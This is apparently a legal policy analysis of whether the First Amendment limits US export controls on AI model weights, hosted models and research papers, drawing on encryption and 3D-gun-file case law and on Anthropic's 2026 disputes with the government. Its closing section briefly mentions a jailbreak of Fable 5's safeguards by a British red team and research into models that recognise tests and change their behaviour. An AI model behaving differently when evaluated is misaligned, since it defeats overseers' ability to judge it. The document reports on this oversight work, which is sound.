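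The leading case on licensing schemes is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect it. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases, courts have required definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike.

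The 1978 memo proposed similar safeguards for cryptography. According to the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), the scheme might have survived if it had set more precise standards for granting licences and required the government to seek prompt judicial review whenever it refused one, so that cryptographers would not have to sue the State Department.

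The EAR do not currently require BIS to defend a license refusal in court. The exporter applies and waits, and ECRA exempts the decision from ordinary judicial review. If *Freedman*'s procedural requirements applied in full, the EAR would probably fail them. The government's best answer is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme for events in parks did not need those procedures because it did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

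The memo stayed inside the government for about two years before a U.S. House subcommittee made it public. The subcommittee's parent committee reported in 1980 that the top lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with the memo. As of mid-September that year, the academics who were discussing with the NSA a voluntary review of cryptography papers had still not received copies.

### The professor and the foreign students

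The Office of Legal Counsel dealt with deemed exports more directly in July 1981, when Commerce asked about a draft revision of the EAR that would have required licences for sharing the results of applied research with foreign nationals. In the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), the office doubted that courts would make a professor get a licence before "releasing" information to foreign students just because it could help someone overhaul certain computer chips.

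The office was more favourable to controls on business deals, relying on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). Edler, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French company technical help and went ahead after the State Department refused it a licence. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial under a narrower reading of the arms rules, but held that the government could require a licence for this kind of help. The Justice Department compared such help to telling an accomplice how to rob a bank, where the speech is part of conduct the government can forbid. A lecturer who only suspects that someone in the audience might take the information abroad is in a much stronger legal position.

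The office also thought the government could punish a wider range of harmful disclosures than it could require licences for in advance. Even a licence requirement might be lawful for information with direct military uses that someone knowingly gave to an adversary.

By 1984 the State Department had drafted an exemption for sharing technical data with full-time foreign employees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) still found some applications of the proposed rules unconstitutional, because the exemption left out part-time staff, students and friends.

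These opinions carry weight within the executive branch but do not bind courts. The EAR now exclude applied research intended for publication, which removes much of what the office objected to in 1981. The office's reasoning would still help someone who shares unpublished technology with a foreign colleague and has no deal with a foreign organisation.

### Karn's book and Karn's disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether the arms rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department decided that they did not, because the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department decided that he needed a licence to export it.

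The State Department told him that it controlled the disk because "it is a product that can perform cryptographic functions", not because of anything it expressed. The distinction made some sense because a disk is more convenient than a book, but anyone abroad who bought the book could type in the code.

Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control as a content-neutral regulation (Huang 2022, *3D Printed Speech*).

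A rule is content-based if it applies because of what someone says, and content-neutral if it is aimed at something else and restricts speech only incidentally. For example, a ban on articles about picking locks is content-based, while a ban on handing out lock picks is content-neutral, even when it stops someone who hands them out to make a point about bad locks.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, so the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny. For laws that restrict speech by regulating conduct, the test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict speech more than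 that interest requires. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under intermediate scrutiny, especially when it cites national security.

Karn appealed, but at the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption controls from the State Department to Commerce, and the appeals court sent the case back. The Commerce Department's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* argued that the appeals court had neither vacated nor reversed the first ruling, and that the new rules were much the same as the old ones. The case later became moot, leaving only one trial judge's decision, which no other court has to follow.

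### Bernstein's win and the ruling that disappeared

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the paper describing it.

Bernstein also sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) the trial judge, Patel, held that the licensing requirement for encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. After Commerce took over the controls, Patel struck down Commerce's version of the requirement in 1997, finding that it was aimed quite specifically at a field of applied scientific research.

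In the same year, two federal judges treated source code as speech but reached opposite results on the same arms rules, so treating code as speech did not settle either case. The judge in Karn's case viewed the rules as a control on a product that happened to consist of text, while Judge Patel viewed them as letting officials decide in advance what a scientist could publish.

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression because it lets them state ideas precisely, as equations do for mathematicians. She did not decide whether object code is expression.

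Fletcher also let Bernstein challenge the encryption rules as a whole, not just their application to Snuffle. The rules failed for much the same reasons as Maryland's film law. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If they referred an application to the President, the decision had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

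The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion when it granted the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce loosened the rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code online after notifying the government. The rehearing became moot, and the court never issued a replacement opinion. Rozenshtein describes this as a settlement with the State Department, but Commerce had by then been in charge of the controls for three years. Lawyers can still quote Fletcher's reasoning, but it does not bind any court, even in California.

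### What Junger did and did not decide

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he needed a licence to export the electronic version of a textbook chapter containing the code, but not the printed version. The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that source code mainly makes computers do things.

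In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

The court in *Junger* chose intermediate scrutiny as the test and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply it to the export rules, which Commerce had just loosened. The decision is binding authority in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee that source code is protected speech, but the court did not decide whether the government can require a licence to export such code.

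Rozenshtein repeats an objection the law professor Orin Kerr made soon after the ruling, that anything can be an expressive way to exchange information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

Kerr makes a good objection to *Junger*'s reasoning, which seems to cover all source code. The objection is weaker against Fletcher's narrower point, because the court had evidence that cryptographers did publish source code for each other to read and criticise.

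### Corley and code that does something

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) tested the same idea outside export law. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing such tools.

The Second Circuit went further than Fletcher, accepting that even object code can be speech between programmers, since some of them can read it. But it upheld the order against Corley. The copyright law applied to DeCSS because of what the program did when run, so the court treated the law as content-neutral and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny.

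The year before, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the same court had considered software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. Customers were supposed to follow the signals without using their own judgement. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect signals used in this way, even though they were in plain English.

Other courts have taken a similar approach. In 2002 a federal judge in California called a program for removing restrictions from e-books "speech at some level", as Huang notes, but refused to dismiss the criminal charges over it. The D.C. Circuit rejected another free-speech challenge to the copyright law in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), again because the law targets what code does.

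*Corley* is still good law in New York, and it helps the government defend any restriction aimed at the effects of code. But a judge ordered Corley to take DeCSS down after hearing from both sides, and nobody had required him to get a licence before posting it. The case therefore gives weak support to a licensing scheme in which officials can refuse permission without going to court.

### The gun files and the State Department

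In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted the design files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The State Department warned that the files might be technical data under ITAR and told the group to take them down. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the department had imposed a prior restraint. It asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could post the files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one without deciding whether the files were speech.

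The majority looked instead at what would happen if an early order turned out to be wrong. Waiting would cause the group some delay if it later won, but if it posted the files and later lost, they would remain available abroad for good. The court added that protecting constitutional rights would ordinarily be the highest public interest, but that the government had asserted "a very strong public interest in national defense and national security". A challenger to any export order could be denied early relief on the same grounds, even with a strong free-speech argument.

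In July 2018, the State Department abruptly settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. In 2019 the judge set aside the decision because the department had not followed administrative law.

The government then moved the files to Commerce's jurisdiction. The states sued again and won another injunction, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions. None of the states' suits resolved whether the files were speech.

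### The Third Circuit's new test

New Jersey also acted on its own. Its attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, and that November the state made it a crime to give anyone there who is not a licensed manufacturer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The group and its allies challenged both the letter and the law. The case reached the Third Circuit after years of argument over whether it belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

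In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the court ruled for New Jersey on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts cannot assume it does. A court tests a restriction under the First Amendment only if the Amendment covers the code, and the speaker may still lose at that stage. The court did not reach that stage in this case.

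Someone who claims First Amendment coverage for code must now show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court will consider whether the code is source code or object code, what it is for, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates, if anything. Code with no expressive purpose or use gets no coverage, so a ban on distributing ransomware does not automatically raise a free-speech problem.

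Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code with musical scores because playing a score is always expressive, whereas running a program may only switch on a dishwasher. She thought code was closer to navigational charts. An earlier court had distinguished an aeronautical chart, which pilots rely on like a compass, from a book about mushrooms.

The group lost largely because its complaint listed many kinds of file without explaining which ones could program a printer, how people used them or what they communicated. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, and New Jersey's statute did not restrict such files. The trial judge had offered the group a chance to add the missing facts, but it declined.

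Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the ruling, because the court did not apply any level of scrutiny to the state's law. It might have had to if the complaint had been better written. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to technicalities and supposed gaps in the facts. That explains why this complaint failed but omits the new rule that later challengers must satisfy.

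The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*). As of early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

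The petition claims that the appeals courts are split, and they are split on source code. A programmer in Ohio can rely on *Junger* and go straight to the question of scrutiny, while a programmer in New Jersey must first show that the code is expressive. The gun files are an awkward case for resolving the split because nobody has established whether they resemble source code.

### What "code is speech" leaves out

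The government cannot escape the First Amendment just because a computer can run what someone wrote. The slogan "code is speech" is right about that, and even the Third Circuit accepts it. Rozenshtein puts the lesson of *Bernstein* more carefully: "Just because something is code does not mean that it is not speech."

Fletcher did not hold that all code is speech, and Krause expressly rejected that claim, though people who use the slogan often mean it. The government won in Karn's case and in *Corley* even though the courts treated the code as speech, while people who use the slogan tend to assume that the government loses once code counts as speech.

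The slogan also draws attention to the code, though the licence requirement may be easier to challenge. Bernstein won because the rules required him to get official permission to publish and put few limits on when officials could refuse. The same objection applied to his paper about Snuffle, which was ordinary scientific writing and would have been speech even if the courts had decided that code was not.

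## Whether the First Amendment protects weights, hosted models and papers

A research paper has the strongest First Amendment protection of the things an AI company might share with a foreigner, and a file of weights probably has the weakest. Training code is closer to the paper. A hosted model is somewhere in between because its users may have a right to receive its answers, even if the model is not speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

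### Papers and training code

The EAR already exclude published papers, so constitutional protection for them would matter mainly if the government changed the rules. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a scheme in which Congress lets an agency classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons research, which is secret from the moment anyone produces it. They conclude that using such a scheme to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint. They favour restricting dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the constitutional obstacle.

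To stop a paper, the government would have to show that publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers usually treat this phrase as the test from the Pentagon Papers case, though it comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. The government could meet this test for very few AI papers. It might meet it for a working method of breaking encryption that banks still use, so the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 would make a better test case for the government than almost any paper on training.

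Mark and Scher think courts may protect commercial research less than academic research, but that seems doubtful for a scientific paper. The Supreme Court gives less protection to advertising and similar speech, and a company's paper on interpretability doesn't propose a sale.

Training code also has a good claim to First Amendment protection. As Mark and Scher point out, people write it, criticise it and teach it in graduate courses, much as cryptographers did with Bernstein's source code. If a model wrote most of the code, the company would have to base its claim on the engineers' direction of the work and their use of the code to explain ideas to each other.

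### The argument that weights only run machines

Rozenshtein compares the source code for a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the weights, which are just a list of numbers. People use weights to make a computer produce answers, so sharing them is more like sharing object code than explaining an idea. Rozenshtein also considers whether weights might be protected as scientific data, like seismograph readings, but argues that people mostly use them to run the model, not to describe the world.

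In a later essay, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield added that nobody writes a model's weights. They argued that the developers of a medium-sized model can hardly be using its weights to communicate, because leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin working out what happens inside one.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct because people don't use them as a medium of communication. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files supports this view, since a developer in New Jersey claiming protection would now have to show what the file communicates and to whom.

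Interpretability researchers complicate this argument because they share weights with each other to study, but Kerr's objection about padlocks applies here too. A researcher who prints a small matrix of weights in a paper to show how a model adds numbers has a much stronger First Amendment claim, because the matrix is part of an explanation.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, the government would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. The government can't ban a video game just because it ships as object code, since players receive something expressive when they run it.

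In 2024 Rozenshtein thought the second exception mattered little, because most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights. That argument is a fair answer to someone who challenges a ban on open weights while hosted models stay available. It doesn't help the government if the government also restricts the hosted model, as Commerce did in June 2026.

### The argument that weights are speech

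Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that both sides of the debate have called too many different things "code". Instructions are distinct from the data a computer works on, and weights are data. In a language model, those data come from human writing.

Paradis argues in three steps that laws aimed at the size, design or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. First, the training text is speech. Second, people choose what goes into it and how much weight each part gets, which is editorial judgement of the kind courts protect. Third, turning the result into unreadable numbers should not remove the protection, since a song on a CD is also unreadable until a machine decodes it.

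*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supports the second step. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive, even when a platform uses algorithms to compile it. Choices about training data also affect what a model produces. Paradis gives the example of a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. China's government vets models' training data for this reason.

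Rozenshtein and colleagues object that nobody can understand raw weights. Paradis replies that the First Amendment protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) also helps Paradis's argument, though Paradis doesn't rely on it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling records of which drugs doctors prescribe, and it described creating and sharing information as speech, even though the records, like weights, were not composed as a message.

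Oddly, this theory gives weights more protection than the code that trains or runs them. Paradis treats algorithms as instructions, and courts have let the government punish people for distributing instructions for making drugs or evading tax. Mark and Scher instead rank code above weights.

The third step is the weakest. A CD plays the same song every time, but a model produces new text that depends on the prompt, and people don't run it to retrieve the training data. The buyers in *Sorrell* could read the records and learn something about doctors, which is not how people use weights. Paradis accepts that weights are much more abstract than ordinary compressed files, but doubts that this matters under existing law. The difference probably does matter, because courts in cases about code keep asking what people use the code for. The first step also gets weaker as developers train models more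 by trial and error on tasks and less on text that people wrote.

Paradis's argument from editorial judgement would be very strong against a law that told developers which political views their models could express. It is weaker against an export rule based on the amount of computation used in training, because such a rule does not depend on what the developer selected.

A court may well avoid choosing between the two sides. It could assume that weights have some protection, apply intermediate scrutiny and decide the case on the government's reasons.

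### A hosted model and its answers

A provider could argue that a hosted model expresses the provider's own values, since AI companies write long documents about how a model should behave and then train it to follow them. *NetChoice* also supports this argument, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned in a separate opinion that the connection to a person's expressive choice may weaken as AI makes more of the decisions.

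A model's answers are easier to defend under the First Amendment on behalf of the people who read them. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject even that defense in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a model doesn't intend to communicate, so its answers are not speech and users have little or no right to receive them. They know of no binding US decision that protects something made without significant, intentional human involvement, and they cite a case in which a federal appeals court declined to consider the free-speech rights of a talking cat.

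Mark and Scher agree that a model is not a speaker with rights of its own, but they think courts will protect its answers when a person uses it as a tool for speaking. Users intend to produce something, even though they can't control every word. Trevino and Nikolich also distinguish answers, where listeners' rights matter, from the weights that generate them.

The argument that speech requires intention is stronger against treating the model as a speaker than against protecting its user. An American who uses a model to draft an essay about export law and posts it online is plainly speaking. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it burdened newspapers, although ink itself is not speech. Someone who only reads a model's answer has a weaker claim, because the Court has never recognised a right to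 receive words that no person composed.

Early signs from lower courts are mixed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights.

Even if a model's answers are speech, the government can restrict some of them. A licence requirement for unpublished instructions on making a nerve agent would be content-based, but the government would have a compelling interest and could define the information fairly precisely. Cutting off all answers to prevent a few dangerous ones would be much harder to defend.

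### Who could bring a case

The developer is the most obvious party to challenge an export order, because companies have free-speech rights and the order would name the developer or directly restrict its work. But the developer also has the most to lose by annoying the government, which may be one reason Anthropic never sued over the June order.

An American user could rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Corliss Lamont, who had been sent a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. The Court based its decision on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it didn't matter whether the publisher in Beijing had any rights.

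Later cases limit the right to receive speech. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak in person. The Court accepted that they had a First Amendment interest but let the government refuse him a visa because it had given a legitimate reason. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court required people who sue as listeners to show a specific connection to the speaker. A paying subscriber who has lost access to a model could probably show that connection, if the court accepts that there is speech to receive.

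In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Supreme Court recognised the free-speech rights of foreigners living in the United States, a group that includes the Indian citizen in Chicago. Visa holders don't have every right that citizens have. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a court upheld a ban on campaign spending by foreigners living in the country temporarily, and the Supreme Court affirmed. But that decision was about taking part in American elections, which has little to do with using a model at work.

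The accountant in Lyon almost certainly can't sue under the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and it said the same rule applies to foreign citizens abroad.

The company could still assert its own right to speak to the accountant. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), American film-makers challenged rules that let officials refuse export certificates to documentaries they considered propaganda. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects communication with audiences abroad, and struck the rules down. So a foreign customer's lack of rights would not by itself defeat a US developer's claim, though the developer would still need to show that it was speaking.

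### What the Supreme Court allows for national security

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech. They treated it as content-neutral because Congress was worried that China could collect data on about 170 million American users, and applied intermediate scrutiny. They also deferred to the government's prediction of what China might do, without requiring proof that China had already done it.

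The government would cite this ruling in almost any case about AI and China. But Congress had passed that law publicly, named the company and explained which foreign adversary concerned it. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. It also did not rely on the secret evidence the government had submitted, which Justice Neil Gorsuch praised in a separate opinion.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a restriction on speech under a stricter test. The law made it a crime to give designated terrorist groups help such as training in how to use international law peacefully. Mark and Scher infer from the ruling that the government doesn't always have to prove an imminent attack, and that it could restrict a dangerous open model because the model would save hostile groups time and resources.

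The comparison with *Holder* is rather loose. The law in that case covered help given to the listed groups or coordinated with them, and it left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for the whole world is more like an independent speaker. The ruling fits better when a company knowingly helps one restricted customer.

### A published licence rule for closed weights

Courts would probably uphold a rule that, like the one BIS withdrew in November 2026, required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that keeps its weights secret can hardly complain that BIS is stopping it from publishing them. The threshold also doesn't depend on the views in the model's answers.

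If weights are not speech, the First Amendment doesn't restrict such a rule at all. If they have the limited protection that *Corley* gave object code, BIS would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. Keeping powerful models from foreign militaries is plainly an important interest, and an exemption for foreign staff, like the one in the January 2025 rule, would help show that BIS had not restricted more than it needed to.

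Under Paradis's theory, BIS would face strict scrutiny, and its compute threshold would be a problem because compute is only a rough measure of danger. The threshold would cover a huge model that is useless for making weapons and miss a small one trained on unpublished virology data.

The EAR's licensing procedure could also raise a First Amendment problem, because it would probably fail *Freedman*'s requirements. BIS would have to argue that those requirements don't apply because its rule is content-neutral, like Chicago's rule for park permits.

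### A ban on open release

A ban on posting weights online is harder to defend because it targets publication. ECRA covers only exports, but people abroad can download any public file, so a ban on exporting the weights would in practice also stop Americans from sharing them openly with each other. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme with proper safeguards would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than an outright ban.

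In Rozenshtein's view, the ban still mostly restricts conduct. A court that gave the weights some protection would look at what the ban left open. If the developer could still publish its papers and training code and offer the model over an API, it could say nearly everything it wanted to. The government would also argue that nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it, an argument that helped it in the gun-file case.

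The government would still need evidence. Courts applying intermediate scrutiny have required it to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will materially reduce it, as Atkinson and colleagues note. If tests show that a model gives amateurs substantial help in making a pathogen, and no comparable model is freely available, a ban on releasing its weights could well survive. If a Chinese laboratory has already posted an equally capable model, the American ban would achieve much less and be harder to justify.

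### A secret order against one company

An order like the June 2026 letter would be the most vulnerable of the three if the First Amendment applies. The company has no public standard for what it may release, and officials don't have to justify the order to a judge before it takes effect. Because the order singles out one company, people may also suspect that officials dislike what the company says.

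The government could answer that the law in *TikTok* also singled out one company. The Court accepted that because of the app's size and its Chinese owner, and the government would need a similarly specific reason here. In its June letter, Commerce gave no such reason for a worldwide restriction, though it might have given one in court.

None of this would help a developer that could not show a restriction on its own speech or its users' speech. Such a developer would need another constitutional argument, and Anthropic was already making one in a different case.

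### The suit over the supply chain label

The government can violate the First Amendment by punishing a company for its public statements, whether or not the company's product is speech. Anthropic relied on this rule when it sued over a label the Defense Department had given it.

The dispute began when the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

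Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic needed two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out unusually direct evidence of the government's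 motive.

Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In its memo justifying the label, the department complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the department had worked under the same usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Days before the label, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without those limits, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage by the company. After the label, officials kept negotiating and told the company they were close to a deal.

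The government argued that it was just choosing a supplier, a role in which courts give it more freedom. Lin held that a boycott reaching contractors' private business was an exercise of power over the public, not a purchasing decision.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, and Judge Gregory Katsas found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the procurement statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

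On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it meant to address. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

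### Whether the June order was retaliation

EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, sees the export order as an extension of the administration's campaign against Anthropic. It points out that other models with similar cyber abilities faced only voluntary testing. (It also attributes the export controls to an executive order, but Commerce imposed them by letter.)

An export order would be easier to challenge than the label in one respect. Commerce was regulating Anthropic, not buying from it, so the department could not claim the extra freedom the government has as a customer. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on what the Defense Department may keep out of its own systems would also be less directly relevant.

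The evidence of motive is much weaker, though. A different department sent the letter after a business partner reported a jailbreak, and Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards. The official who accused Anthropic of "recklessness" was criticising how it had handled the security problem, not an essay or an interview. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, although OpenAI had not publicly fought the Pentagon in the same way. Commerce could therefore argue that it would have restricted Fable even if Amodei had never criticised anyone.

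Anthropic could have cited the earlier hostility, the order's breadth and the tests in which weaker models found the same flaws. That evidence might have persuaded a judge to let it look for internal messages about the decision. But without evidence like Hegseth's public statements, the company would have had trouble winning.

The rule against retaliation also limits informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't use threats of regulatory action to make private companies punish or suppress someone's speech. If the government threatened to hold up a company's next model unless it withheld a research paper, the company might have a claim even without a formal order. A request that the company was free to refuse would not give it a claim.

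### The Berman Amendment

Congress has also protected some information by statute, which can be simpler to rely on than the First Amendment. The Berman Amendment of 1988 stops the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, to block imports or exports of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Congress broadened the amendment in 1994 to apply regardless of format or means of transmission.

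The sanctions law's exemption for informational materials helped TikTok in 2020, when President Trump tried to use that law to ban the app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos people shared were informational materials, and neither had to decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. Congress later passed a separate law without that exemption. TikTok could then challenge the ban only on constitutional grounds, and it lost.

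ECRA has no general equivalent of the amendment. Presidents used the sanctions law to keep the EAR in force from 2001 to 2018, so the amendment applied to the EAR too, at least formally, but with a large exception for items controlled under the old export statute for national security reasons. Because ECRA replaced that arrangement, someone challenging an ordinary EAR control can't rely on the amendment.

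The exception is section 4817, the power over emerging technologies, where Congress incorporated the sanctions law's limits. Commerce cited this power as its second ground in June. Legion's lawsuit relied on the limits, but no court considered the argument.

If a file of numbers counts as information, an open-weight file fits the Berman Amendment fairly well, because the whole file exists before anyone downloads it. Hosted answers are harder to fit, because the Treasury has long read the amendment as covering only works that are finished when the transaction takes place, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. A provider could reply that Congress broadened the amendment because the Treasury had read it too narrowly, and that a user receives only information.

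Even a win on this point would have left the June letter's military-intelligence ground standing, because that provision has no exemption for informational materials.

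## What the rules do to safety research across borders

Most outside testing of closed AI models requires only prompts and answers, so a licence requirement for model weights would mainly affect foreign staff inside US laboratories. A requirement that covers all use, like the June 2026 order, also cuts off people abroad who look for faults in American models. That order cut off a British government team that had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards a few days earlier.

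### Who would need a licence

The table compares the two kinds of control. It assumes that weights count as technology, that the control covers every country and that no exception applies. The last column also assumes that Commerce is right to treat using a hosted model as an export, which is doubtful.

| Group | Access the work needs | Control on weights | Control on all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff at a US laboratory | Anything from prompts to the weights | Licence for those who work with the weights | Licence for all of them |
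| Outside evaluators | Prompts, often with filters off | None, unless they get weights or bulk activations | Licence for foreign staff, and for anyone working abroad |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The same, ideally before release | None, unless it gets weights or bulk activations | Licence for everyone in London |
| Universities abroad working with a US laboratory | Prompts, sometimes weights | Licence for unpublished weights | Licence for any access |
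| Foreign students on a US project | Often open weights, sometimes a closed model | Licence for unpublished weights | Licence for any access to the closed model |

A control on all use would apply to a tester in London even if the tester were a US citizen. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes the work of Xander Davies, an American who leads the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI). A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Under such a control, the developer would need a licence for Davies to use its model in London but not in Boston.

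A control on weights would probably affect outside testers more over time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated. AISI, for example, studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model's answers alone may not show this, and a researcher who reads its activations in bulk is close to receiving its weights.

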